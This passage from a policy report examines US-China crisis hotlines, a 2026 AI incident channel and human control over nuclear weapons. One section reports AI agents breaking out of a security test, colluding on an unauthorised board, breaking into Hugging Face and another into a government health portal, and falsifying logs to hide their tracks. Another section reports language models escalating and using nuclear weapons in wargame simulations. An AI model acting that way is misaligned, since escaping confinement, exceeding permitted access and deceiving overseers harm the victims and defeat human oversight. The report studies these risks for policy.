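Two cases cannot show how much the hotline reduced the risk of war. Ruhl admits that its effectiveness is hard to judge, since governments keep most crisis messages secret and nobody can observe what would have happened without the line.

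The Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971 added a duty for each superpower to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to do everything it could to make its own weapon harmless in such an incident, to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems, and to give notice of some missile launches.

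Ruhl, who manages a fund that has paid for research on similar ideas, wants the United States and China to sign an AI version. The agreement could use the existing lines, and might also require notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. In one of his scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military needs to tell the Chinese military that the drone's actions are unintended. In another, a laboratory in a third country has lost control of an advanced system, which is gathering money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Neither government is at fault, and a line between them would help them act together, perhaps within minutes.

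Nuclear weapons were easier to cover with such an agreement because the superpowers owned all of theirs and knew where they were. Private companies own most advanced AI. Because many Chinese models are free to download, an agent built on one could do damage from almost any country, and Beijing might not know who was running it.

### The lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have two publicly known crisis lines. The leaders' hotline dates from 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries dates from 2008.

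The crisis lines between the United States and China have a worse record than the Soviet line. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats said afterwards that they had called Chinese officials for hours without getting an answer. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. This account of the unanswered calls comes from the American side, and later American officials made similar complaints. Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in the Biden White House, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the crisis lines, the phones had rung for hours in an empty room.

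In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and Beijing cut off military contacts in protest. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, describes this as suspending the hotline. China's foreign ministry published a narrower list at the time, cancelling talks between regional commanders, policy talks between the defence ministries, and meetings on safety at sea. Beijing therefore may never have formally closed the telephone link, though an open line is of little use if one side refuses to talk.

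The clearest refusal, which both governments acknowledge, came in February 2023. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Xi and Biden agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, but the two sides made little use of them, according to UA.News. A year later the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Relations between the militaries have since improved. Dong and Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, agreed in October 2025 to set up military communication channels. In August 2026 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces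 in the Pacific, met the head of China's Eastern Theater Command in Canada, the first such in-person meeting in two years.

In one well-known success, American officials learned in 2020 that the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead of any attack: "It's not going to be a surprise." Ruhl counts this among the cases in which a line seems to have calmed things down. The reassurance is slightly odd, since a general planning a surprise attack would have said the same, but Milley's counterpart had dealt with him before.

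### Why the phone goes unanswered

A government can show anger by refusing to talk. Beijing, for example, treats military contact partly as a reward for good relations and withdraws it when displeased. Cancelling a meeting has far fewer drawbacks than imposing sanctions or moving warships, and the other side notices at once.

Some Chinese officials and scholars also suspect that crisis lines mainly benefit the United States. American ships and planes operate near China's coast far more often than Chinese ones do near America's, and Washington may feel freer to send them if it can count on a telephone call to contain the fallout from a collision. This argument is plausible, but it gives China no reason to ignore a call once a collision has happened.

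Answering a hotline call also commits the officer who picks up to a position. In the first hours after an accident, Chinese officers may not know what their own side did, and the Party leadership may not have settled on a public line. Saying the wrong thing can ruin an officer's career, so it is safer to follow the usual practice and let the phone ring. This is probably the most important reason for China's silence in 2001, and it would be stronger in an AI accident, where the facts would be harder to establish.

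In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described another motive for cutting communication. It can be a bargaining move, because someone who cannot be reached cannot hear a threat or be asked for a concession. If Chinese leaders expect the American caller to demand something, they may prefer to leave the call unanswered and let the Americans worry.

All four reasons grow stronger as tension rises. They might weaken if the call were about a shared technical problem that both governments had practised handling, because answering would then be routine and would not imply a political concession.

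### The 2026 channel

In its statement on Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence) and a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents, according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. It said the next exchange would take place by November 2026. The Chinese statement, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has almost the same sentences, but with "AI" in place of "SI" and the next exchange "in" rather than "by" November. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" on the name "SI", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

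The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. This was its fourth meeting, as a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026), a bilingual transcript, although UA.News calls it the first. The spokesman listed avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation" among the topics. The American account, relayed in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions additional crisis channels and faster ways to communicate. Neither side announced a signed memorandum or said that the group had discussed AI.

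On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the AI dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Published accounts of the Shenzhen summit add little about the channel. Xi and Trump agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi also asked for more communication and coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). No written statement included the understanding on human involvement in military decisions,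 according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, because "it may be too super". He gave no details, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls the announcement a significant change for a president who has said that regulation would help China. By late November, neither government seemed to have announced that the incident channel was working or that the dialogue's promised November session had taken place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

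### What the two governments have left open

The White House did not define "incident". Stan reports that American negotiators had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. That criterion leaves each government to decide what threatens its own security.

Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, differed on which incidents an AI channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at a Washington consultancy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would include deliberate attacks with AI as well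 as accidents in research.

A low threshold like Triolo's would produce many reports, most of them about trivial break-ins, but the officials who handled them would get to know each other. Chan's higher threshold would avoid that work, but the first call would come during an emergency, between people who had never used the line, about damage the victim had already noticed. The low threshold seems better for preventing war, provided junior technical staff can handle the routine cases.

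It is also unclear who would answer. Bessent led the American side in setting up the channel, and his usual counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, runs economic policy. They meet often, but neither commands soldiers or hackers. The officials who met in the defence working group, an American principal director and a Chinese senior colonel, know about military crises but don't supervise AI companies. If a private company's agents broke into a Chinese government network, it might not be clear which group should take the call. Trump had also just replaced the White House cyber director, after a run of technology outages.

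Sisson says that an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons, or infrastructure of similar importance, should reach both leaders quickly. Neither government has published a time limit for reporting this or any other kind of incident. Without one, an official in Beijing who has heard nothing for six hours can't tell whether Washington is investigating, has not noticed or is stalling.

Governments can report only the incidents that companies tell them about. Triolo says that each country would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for passing those reports on and technical staff to handle them. In 2024, Ruhl could point to a Biden executive order that required American companies to tell the government about their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on advanced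 AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but the reports go to a state emergency office that has no channel to the Chinese government.

American politics may keep some of these gaps open. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An incident channel with fixed duties isn't global governance, but critics could easily use that label to attack a rule requiring American companies to report accidents so that Washington can tell Beijing.

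### If the victim had been Chinese

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would be scored. Reuters, as cited by VOA, reported that they also tried to hide their tracks by falsifying logs. Australia, a US ally, later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for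 health data.

Suppose the files the agents wanted had been on a network run by the Chinese state. The table shows a case where Chinese defenders notice after twelve hours, the incident channel is working, and OpenAI needs four days after the alarm to find the cause, about as long as it took after Hugging Face's announcement.

| Time since break-in | What Chinese officials know | What the Americans know | Who can call |
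|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Nothing | OpenAI thinks its agents are sealed inside a test | Nobody |
| Hour 12 | Hundreds of intruders are working together and altering logs | Nothing | Beijing, to ask |
| Hour 24 | Leaders have heard that it may be an American operation | Beijing has asked; officials begin checking with spy agencies, the military and AI companies | Washington, to say it is looking |
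| Hour 36 | Washington denies responsibility | The agencies say it is not theirs; no company has found anything | Washington, but only to deny |
| Hour 120 | Four days of unexplained attack | OpenAI finds that its agents did it | OpenAI must tell Washington, and Washington must tell Beijing |

At hour 12 Beijing may well decide not to ask, because the attack looks to its defenders like the work of a state, and a question would show the attacker what they had spotted. Few criminals run hundreds of coordinated intruders, and accidents don't usually falsify logs. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced a similar puzzle about whether a government or a runaway AI was behind an attack.

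If Beijing does ask, the Americans will find it hard to answer even if they are innocent. Their intelligence agencies presumably run operations in Chinese networks, so officials have to make sure that this is not one of them before they deny it. They may also worry that a quick denial now will make a slower answer next time look like a confession. The most useful message at hour 24 is therefore modest. Washington could say that it did not order the attack as far as it knows, that it has asked every major AI company to check, and that a named engineer will take calls from the Chinese defenders, which would give Beijing something to do other than prepare a response.

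By hour 120 Washington can offer much better evidence. It could supply OpenAI's instructions to the agents, the agents' messages to each other, and a full list of the machines and passwords they had compromised. It could also announce the minute when OpenAI would shut the agents down, so that the Chinese defenders could watch the intrusion stop. But the shutdown would prove only that Americans controlled the agents, and a suspicious official could read it as a sign of guilt. The list is the best evidence, for the reason in the Bayes calculation above. The 70,000 messages would also help because they would be hard to forge in a few days, although agents that had altered logs might make every record suspect.

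OpenAI would not want to hand over most of this, because the messages would show a rival country how its unreleased agents reason and attack. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well the governments protect sensitive information, and this example supports his concern. The two governments could agree in advance on which records a company would show and to whom. They could also ask companies to register the internet addresses they use for dangerous tests. If China had had such a list at hour 12, its defenders might have recognised the source as a laboratory.

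Outside investigators would come too late. METR and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, did not publish their reports on the real attack until 26 August, 46 days after it began.

### Does talk help when motives are mixed?

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann gave a reason to distrust such messages, which the pre-emption model from the last section illustrates. In that model, a government loses 40 if it strikes alone, 80 if both sides strike, and 100 if only its rival does. Whatever a government intends to do, it is better off if its rival waits. If it waits, it then loses nothing instead of 100, and if it strikes, it loses 40 instead of 80. It would therefore send the same reassuring message in either case, so the rival learns nothing from it.

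Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's "Arms Races and Negotiations" (2004) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two countries simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. Almost every possible government would prefer that neither country build, but would want to build if it expected the other to. A few would build regardless of what the other did. Neither country knows which kind of government it faces.

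Without talks, even a small chance that a government is aggressive can lead every government to build. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival would build no matter what. A nervous government might find that risk of falling behind too high, and build as well. If there is a 15 percent chance that the rival is that nervous, the total risk rises to 25 percent, which leads slightly less nervous governments to build, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström give conditions under which this continues until both countries are certain to build, though almost any two governments would have preferred that neither build.

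They then let the two countries exchange messages before deciding whether to arm. If the chance of meeting an aggressive government is small enough, there is an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone, in which an arms race almost never happens. So non-binding messages can keep mutual fear from escalating. However, there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages, and the theory doesn't determine which one will occur. The result also depends, like Katzke and Futerman's, on most governments preferring mutual restraint to winning alone.

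Talk can also do harm. A later article by the same two economists, "The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict" (2012), adds an outside extremist who can speak publicly to both sides. A hawkish extremist can set off a conflict that neither government wanted, because each expects the other to react to the provocation. A private, authenticated line offers some protection, because officials can use it to ask each other about an alarming public claim.

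Simple messages appear more effective in laboratory experiments than Aumann's argument suggests. Russell Cooper and three colleagues (1992) had pairs of players choose between a safe option and one that paid more only if both chose it. Without messages, almost everyone eventually chose the safe option. When one player could announce a choice beforehand, about half the pairs reached the better result, and when both could, about nine in ten did. Gary Charness later tested Aumann's point directly and found that players mostly sent honest messages and believed them, though less so when the sender had made the choice before writing. That exception is worrying because a government that has already decided to attack is in the same position as those senders.

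In David Sally's 1995 review of experiments on games like the prisoner's dilemma, players cooperated much more when they could talk first, although each would have earned more by cheating.

Few experiments test pre-emption. In one, Simunovic and colleagues (2013) gave two players buttons that cost the presser a little money and the other player a lot. Many people pressed when both had a button, but hardly any did when only they had one, so fear seems to have driven most of the attacks. This supports Schelling's account of why people strike, but the players could not send messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether communication would have prevented attacks.

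This evidence only weakly supports an AI hotline. The players were mostly students with small sums at stake, their messages arrived instantly, and nobody could ignore a call or fake one. They also did not face a rival who might soon grow too strong to resist. The experiments give some reason to think that two governments that both want peace would benefit from talking, but they provide little evidence about what a government would do once it had begun to prefer war.

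### Accidents and deliberate attacks

After an accident, the caller has true information that the other side would want. In the pre-emption model, this information lowers q, the other side's estimate of the chance that it will be attacked. If racing pressure had cut the threshold for striking from 0.67 to 0.5, a break-in that raised q to 0.6 would cause a war, and a convincing explanation that brought q back to 0.3 would prevent it. The channel could therefore matter more late in the race than it does now, although leaders would be more likely to suspect a trick.

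A preventive attack has a different cause. In the large-shift case from the last section, the declining state attacked because it expected to do worse by waiting than by fighting, and a telephone call would not have changed that. Chinese leaders could believe everything American officials told them and still conclude that they had to act before the American project succeeded. They would also not want to warn the Americans, just as Brezhnev did not want to warn Carter.

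An honest incident report might even make matters worse. An official who explained that 700 agents had worked together, without orders, to break into a protected network and cover their tracks would also tell Beijing how capable American agents had become. This could change the minds of any Chinese leaders who had doubted that the United States was close to transformative AI.

A hotline could still help to stop a limited attack from growing into a general war. The attacker could explain that it had sabotaged one data centre and planned nothing more, and the victim might believe this if the damage matched that account. But expecting to be able to make that call would also lower f, a government's expected loss from striking first, and make the sabotage slightly more attractive.

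## Human control over the use of nuclear weapons

A hotline message can stop a nuclear launch only while someone is still deciding whether to launch. If a computer could give the order by itself, a false alarm might start a nuclear war before anyone could use the hotline. Biden and Xi addressed this danger in Lima on 16 November 2024.

### The Lima statement

The two leaders signed no joint text. Each government published its own summary of the meeting, and their sentences on nuclear weapons differ by one word. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), they "stressed" the need. In the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting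 Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published a few hours later, a spokesperson also used "affirmed" and placed the sentence among the meeting's "common understandings".

The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, although it follows remarks about AI in both readouts. In Chinese state media, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) reported that the leaders wanted human control "instead of AI". According to the American readout, both leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese readout omits this, but the spokesperson's overview includes it, so Beijing apparently did not object to it.

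Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made this statement together before. Asked what the agreement would look like in practice, he said that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there", according to the White House transcript. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He described a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He did not predict any further steps.

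GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reports that China had resisted for months. When a reporter asked whether China's position had changed, Sullivan said only that there had been no such agreement at the leaders' meeting a year earlier and now there was one. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considered the sentence on nuclear weapons the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

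The statement is a weak commitment. It affirms the need to maintain human control, which is not quite a promise to do so, and "maintain" suggests that both governments thought they already had it. Neither readout defines human control or provides any way to check for it. The statement also does not bind later presidents. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out, he answered, "No, obviously not."

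Verifying human control would be difficult even if both governments wanted it. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether the software in a bunker requires a person's approval, and engineers could change that software overnight.

### What human control means

In the narrowest sense, people control the decision if no nuclear weapon can be launched until an authorized person orders it. In a more demanding sense, that person must also be able to refuse, which takes enough time, some information that does not come from the machine, and a real chance that a refusal will not be overridden. The Lima wording fits both senses. The choice between them matters a great deal in four hard cases.

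**An AI recommends a launch and the leader has minutes to approve it.** A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States. Officers must first detect it and assemble the president's advisers, so a president who wants to fire before it lands may have ten minutes or less to decide. If a computer recommends a launch and the president says yes, the decision meets the narrow sense of human control, whether or not the president could have said no. The Lima statement almost certainly allows this arrangement, because neither government has ever said how long a leader must have to think.

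**AI interprets early-warning data.** In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip had caused American warning displays to show an attack by thousands of Soviet missiles.

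A program that interprets such data launches nothing, so it lies outside the Lima wording, but it can largely determine what the leader decides. Suppose that in any given hour of a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a real attack is under way. A program catches 99 of every 100 real attacks and raises a false alarm in only 1 of every 1,000 peaceful hours. When it sounds the alarm, the chance that the attack is real is

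0.001 × 0.99 / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.001) = 0.50

The program would be 99.9 percent accurate, yet half its alarms would be false, so an alarm would mean a 0.5 chance of attack. In the pre-emption model set out earlier, a government struck first once it put the chance of being attacked above 0.67, so it would not strike in response to this alarm. Racing pressure lowered the threshold to 0.5, and the same alarm would then bring the government to the point of striking.

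**A system could launch nuclear weapons after an attack has killed the country's leaders.** The Soviet Union built a system close to this, called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that the designers considered full automation but settled on a small crew of officers in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles if the leadership had switched the system on during a crisis, contact with the high command had failed, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions.

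A fully automatic version of Perimeter would break the Lima pledge on any natural reading. Its owner could argue that a leader had decided in advance by switching the system on, but that argument would excuse almost any automatic launch. The existing Perimeter would probably comply because it has a crew. The pledge refers to "human control" without specifying which humans, so a few junior officers cut off from everyone else would count.

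**AI steers conventional strikes that hit nuclear command systems.** James Acton's "Escalation through Entanglement" (2018) describes how nuclear and non-nuclear forces share equipment. American satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also help defend against ordinary missiles, so an enemy fighting a conventional war has a reason to attack them. The Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among those that could lead the United States to consider a nuclear response.

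Suppose an AI system draws up a list of 800 targets for a conventional campaign, an officer approves it in an evening, and one of the targets is a radio station that also carries orders to nuclear submarines. Nobody on the attacking side has decided to use nuclear weapons, so the Lima statement does not apply. But the victim may conclude that the attacker is trying to cut off its ability to retaliate, and the war could turn nuclear without either side choosing it. Of the four cases, this seems the most likely to arise in a war over Taiwan.

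### Promises with a wider scope

The United States, Britain and France had already gone further than the Lima wording. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The promise covers early warning and advice as well as the steps after the order. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 contained a similar promise, and Britain's defence AI strategy that year committed the country to keeping human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI.

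In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar declaration. At a conference in Seoul that September, about sixty countries endorsed a document on military AI that repeated the "informing and executing" wording. China attended but did not endorse it. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted the shorter sentence. The Seoul document covered much else, so China may have had other objections, but the sequence suggests that it was willing to commit to human control over the final decision but not over everything that leads up to it.

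The US defence authorisation act that Biden signed in December 2024 made it national policy that AI must not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. This rules out a launch that proceeds unless someone objects, but the provision is a statement of policy and creates no penalty.

Some members of Congress have wanted a firmer rule. A bipartisan 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have denied federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control", which it defined as human control over the choice of targets and the time, place and manner of use. Congress did not pass it. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills on military AI, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. One concerns human responsibility for defence systems,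 and the other concerns the skills of the people who use them. Neither had passed by late November. The concern with skills is sensible, because an officer who has never assessed a radar track without a computer is poorly prepared to overrule the computer.

In December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution, led by Mexico, asking nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that command systems containing AI will stay under human control and will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia were among those that voted against it.

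The resolution asked for more than Lima did, so the American vote a year later was not necessarily a retreat. The resolution covered the whole command system and called for published doctrine, and it made both requests in a text about the risks of nuclear weapons, a kind of text that nuclear powers tend to resist whatever the details. The vote does show that states agree on the principle but not on who may ask a nuclear power to explain how the principle applies.

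### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The public knows of it mainly from Scott Bessent's CNBC interview the next day, in which he gave three versions of it. He said that people should have a part in every military decision SI makes, and that SI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Later he said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

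The first of these promises covers every decision, down to a drone's choice of which truck to hit. The second covers only major actions but applies for as long as they last. The third requires only that a person start the operation, so a general could keep it by approving an invasion and then leaving every strike to software.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, and that they still have to define "major" operations and decide how much human participation is enough. China has not publicly confirmed any of Bessent's versions, and Xi's vaguer call to keep AI under human control could refer to chatbots as easily as to missiles. The only AI item that The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* mentions from the Chinese readout is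 greater cooperation.

The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration repeating that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces the sentence about nuclear war to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 and lists UN reform, fuel and international courts as the declaration's other main subjects. The declaration does not seem to have brought Russia, the country that built Perimeter, into the Lima pledge, though it would have been a natural place to do so.

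The table applies the four hard cases to the main wordings. For Shenzhen it uses the last of Bessent's versions.

| Case | Lima, 2024 | US, Britain and France, 2022 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader has minutes to approve AI's advice | Allowed | Allowed if people also control the advice | Allowed |
| AI interprets early-warning data | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Automatic launch after leaders die | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
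| AI-steered conventional strike hits nuclear command | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed if a person launched the operation |

The Shenzhen promise could add most in the last row, because it is the only one of these promises that covers conventional war. But it would help only if the person involved knew which targets serve the enemy's nuclear forces, and Bessent's wording does not require that.

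Both militaries are also moving towards faster decisions. Frudd notes that in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to act faster than its opponents. He expects commanders to start relying on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He also says that researchers have few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, and he wants them to develop more now.

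### Language models in simulated crises

To study how AI would make decisions, researchers have had language models play national leaders. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first large studies, "Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" (2024). Eight fictional countries interacted for 14 simulated days, and in each run the same model controlled all eight. Each day every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the results. The team tested five models from three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

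All five models tended to escalate, even when the scenario started calmly, and often built up their arms. Nuclear strikes were rare. The worst behaviour came from a raw version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to behave as an assistant. It once justified a nuclear strike on the grounds that its country had the weapons and so should use them. However, nobody would put a raw model in charge of anything, and all five models are now several generations old.

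In a 2025 benchmark, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared the advice of seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. Some models, including a version of Alibaba's Qwen, recommended escalation much more readily than others, such as GPT-4o. Models also tended to suggest milder action when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. If leaders on both sides of a crisis relied on such advice, the recommendations they received might depend on which models their staff used.

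Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, used newer models in "AI Arms and Influence" (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's move. It then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match, so it could bluff. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the model had intended, to imitate accidents in war.

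In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever chose any of the options for making concessions. Threats more often made the opponent escalate than back down. The models also reasoned skilfully about bluffing and each other's beliefs, so simple confusion does not explain the results.

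The most relevant result for an AI race is that GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a known final turn. It won three-quarters of those games, but in games without a fixed end it was restrained and lost every time. A government that believes its rival will soon have transformative AI also faces a deadline. A model advising that government might abandon its caution when caution mattered most, and tests without a deadline would not reveal this.

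The figure of 20 games in 21 does not measure the chance that a real AI system would use nuclear weapons. Even within the simulation, if the games were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 76 percent to nearly 100. Payne set the rules, including how a side wins, how accidents happen and how much a battlefield nuclear strike helps, and different rules could well produce different rates. The models were also playing a role with no real city at risk, and their training data included a great deal of fiction and history about nuclear crises, in which the weapons tend to matter to the plot.

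Real command systems are also very different from simulations. No government is known to have given a language model authority over nuclear weapons. Warning systems use specialised software and sensors, officers authenticate orders with codes, and several people have to act together to launch a missile from its silo. Simulations with chatbots do not show how these parts would fail. They are more informative about what could happen when staff officers ask a language model to summarise a crisis or list the options. A model that treats a nuclear strike as just another step in escalation may write that list differently from an experienced adviser, and a leader with ten minutes to decide may never learn which options the model left out.

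### Is a cheap promise worth having?

The best argument for the Lima pledge is that governments give up very little by keeping it. A race tempts governments to break promises that make winning harder, but a promise not to let a computer order a nuclear launch barely affects their chances. A country that expected to lose the race would gain almost nothing by breaking the pledge, because its leader can order a strike in person, and automating the decision would frighten the leader's own generals. The pledge may therefore outlast more ambitious agreements, including any that limit AI development itself.

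A sceptic would reply that this is only because the pledge rules out nothing that either side planned to do. Sullivan's remark that he saw no imminent risk supports this view. A suspicious rival also learns very little from the pledge, because a government that secretly kept an automatic launch system would make the same statement as one that did not.

But China's months of resistance suggest that it gave something up by making the pledge, even if nobody outside Beijing knows what the objection was. A promise that matches current plans can also matter if those plans change. An American official or a Chinese officer who opposed a future proposal to automate retaliation could point out that the country's leader had publicly affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. This benefit is modest, and smaller in Beijing than in Washington because a Chinese general has less room to argue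 with the leadership.

A better objection is that pressure for speed could make the pledge ineffective without anyone breaking it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the American nuclear forces, said a few weeks before Lima that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions. The two parts of that policy conflict. Suppose a program wrongly recommends a launch in 1 crisis in 100, and the leader rejects 9 of every 10 wrong recommendations. A mistaken launch then happens in 1 crisis in 1,000. Now suppose engineers improve the program until it errs in only 1 crisis in 200, but leaders, who trust it more and have less time to check, reject only 3 wrong recommendations in 10. The rate of mistaken launches becomes 0.005 × 0.7, or 3.5 in 1,000 crises, which is more than three times the original rate even though the program errs half as often and a person still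 decides.

People can rely too much on advice from machines. In "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice. People who knew a little about AI were especially prone to trust its advice too much, and those who knew more were less so. Few heads of government are experts on AI, so they may be prone to the same mistake.

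Faster analysis could instead give a leader more time. If a program recognised a false alarm in one minute instead of six, the leader would have five more minutes to think. That benefit disappears if the military uses the saved minutes to launch sooner. China traditionally had no need for split-second decisions, because its policy was to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate later. But the Pentagon's annual reports describe a shift towards launching as soon as sensors detect an incoming attack. Under that policy, a Chinese leader would have the same ten minutes to decide as an American one, with a newer and less tested warning system.

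The obvious fix would be to extend the Lima sentence to cover "informing" decisions, as the 2022 formula does, but China has already passed over that wording once, so a narrower promise might be easier to get. Each side could promise never to launch on a computer's assessment alone, and to require confirmation from a second kind of sensor and from an officer who had seen the raw data. The United States would give up little, since its practice already calls for two kinds of sensor. How much China would give up depends on how quickly its newer radars and satellites can confirm each other's warnings, which its leaders might not want to reveal.

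No version of the pledge addresses the case of a leader who chooses war. If Chinese leaders decided, after long discussion, to bomb American data centres before an AI project succeeded, humans would have been in control throughout. The same would be true if an American president ordered a nuclear strike for fear of losing the race.

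## Openness about AI projects

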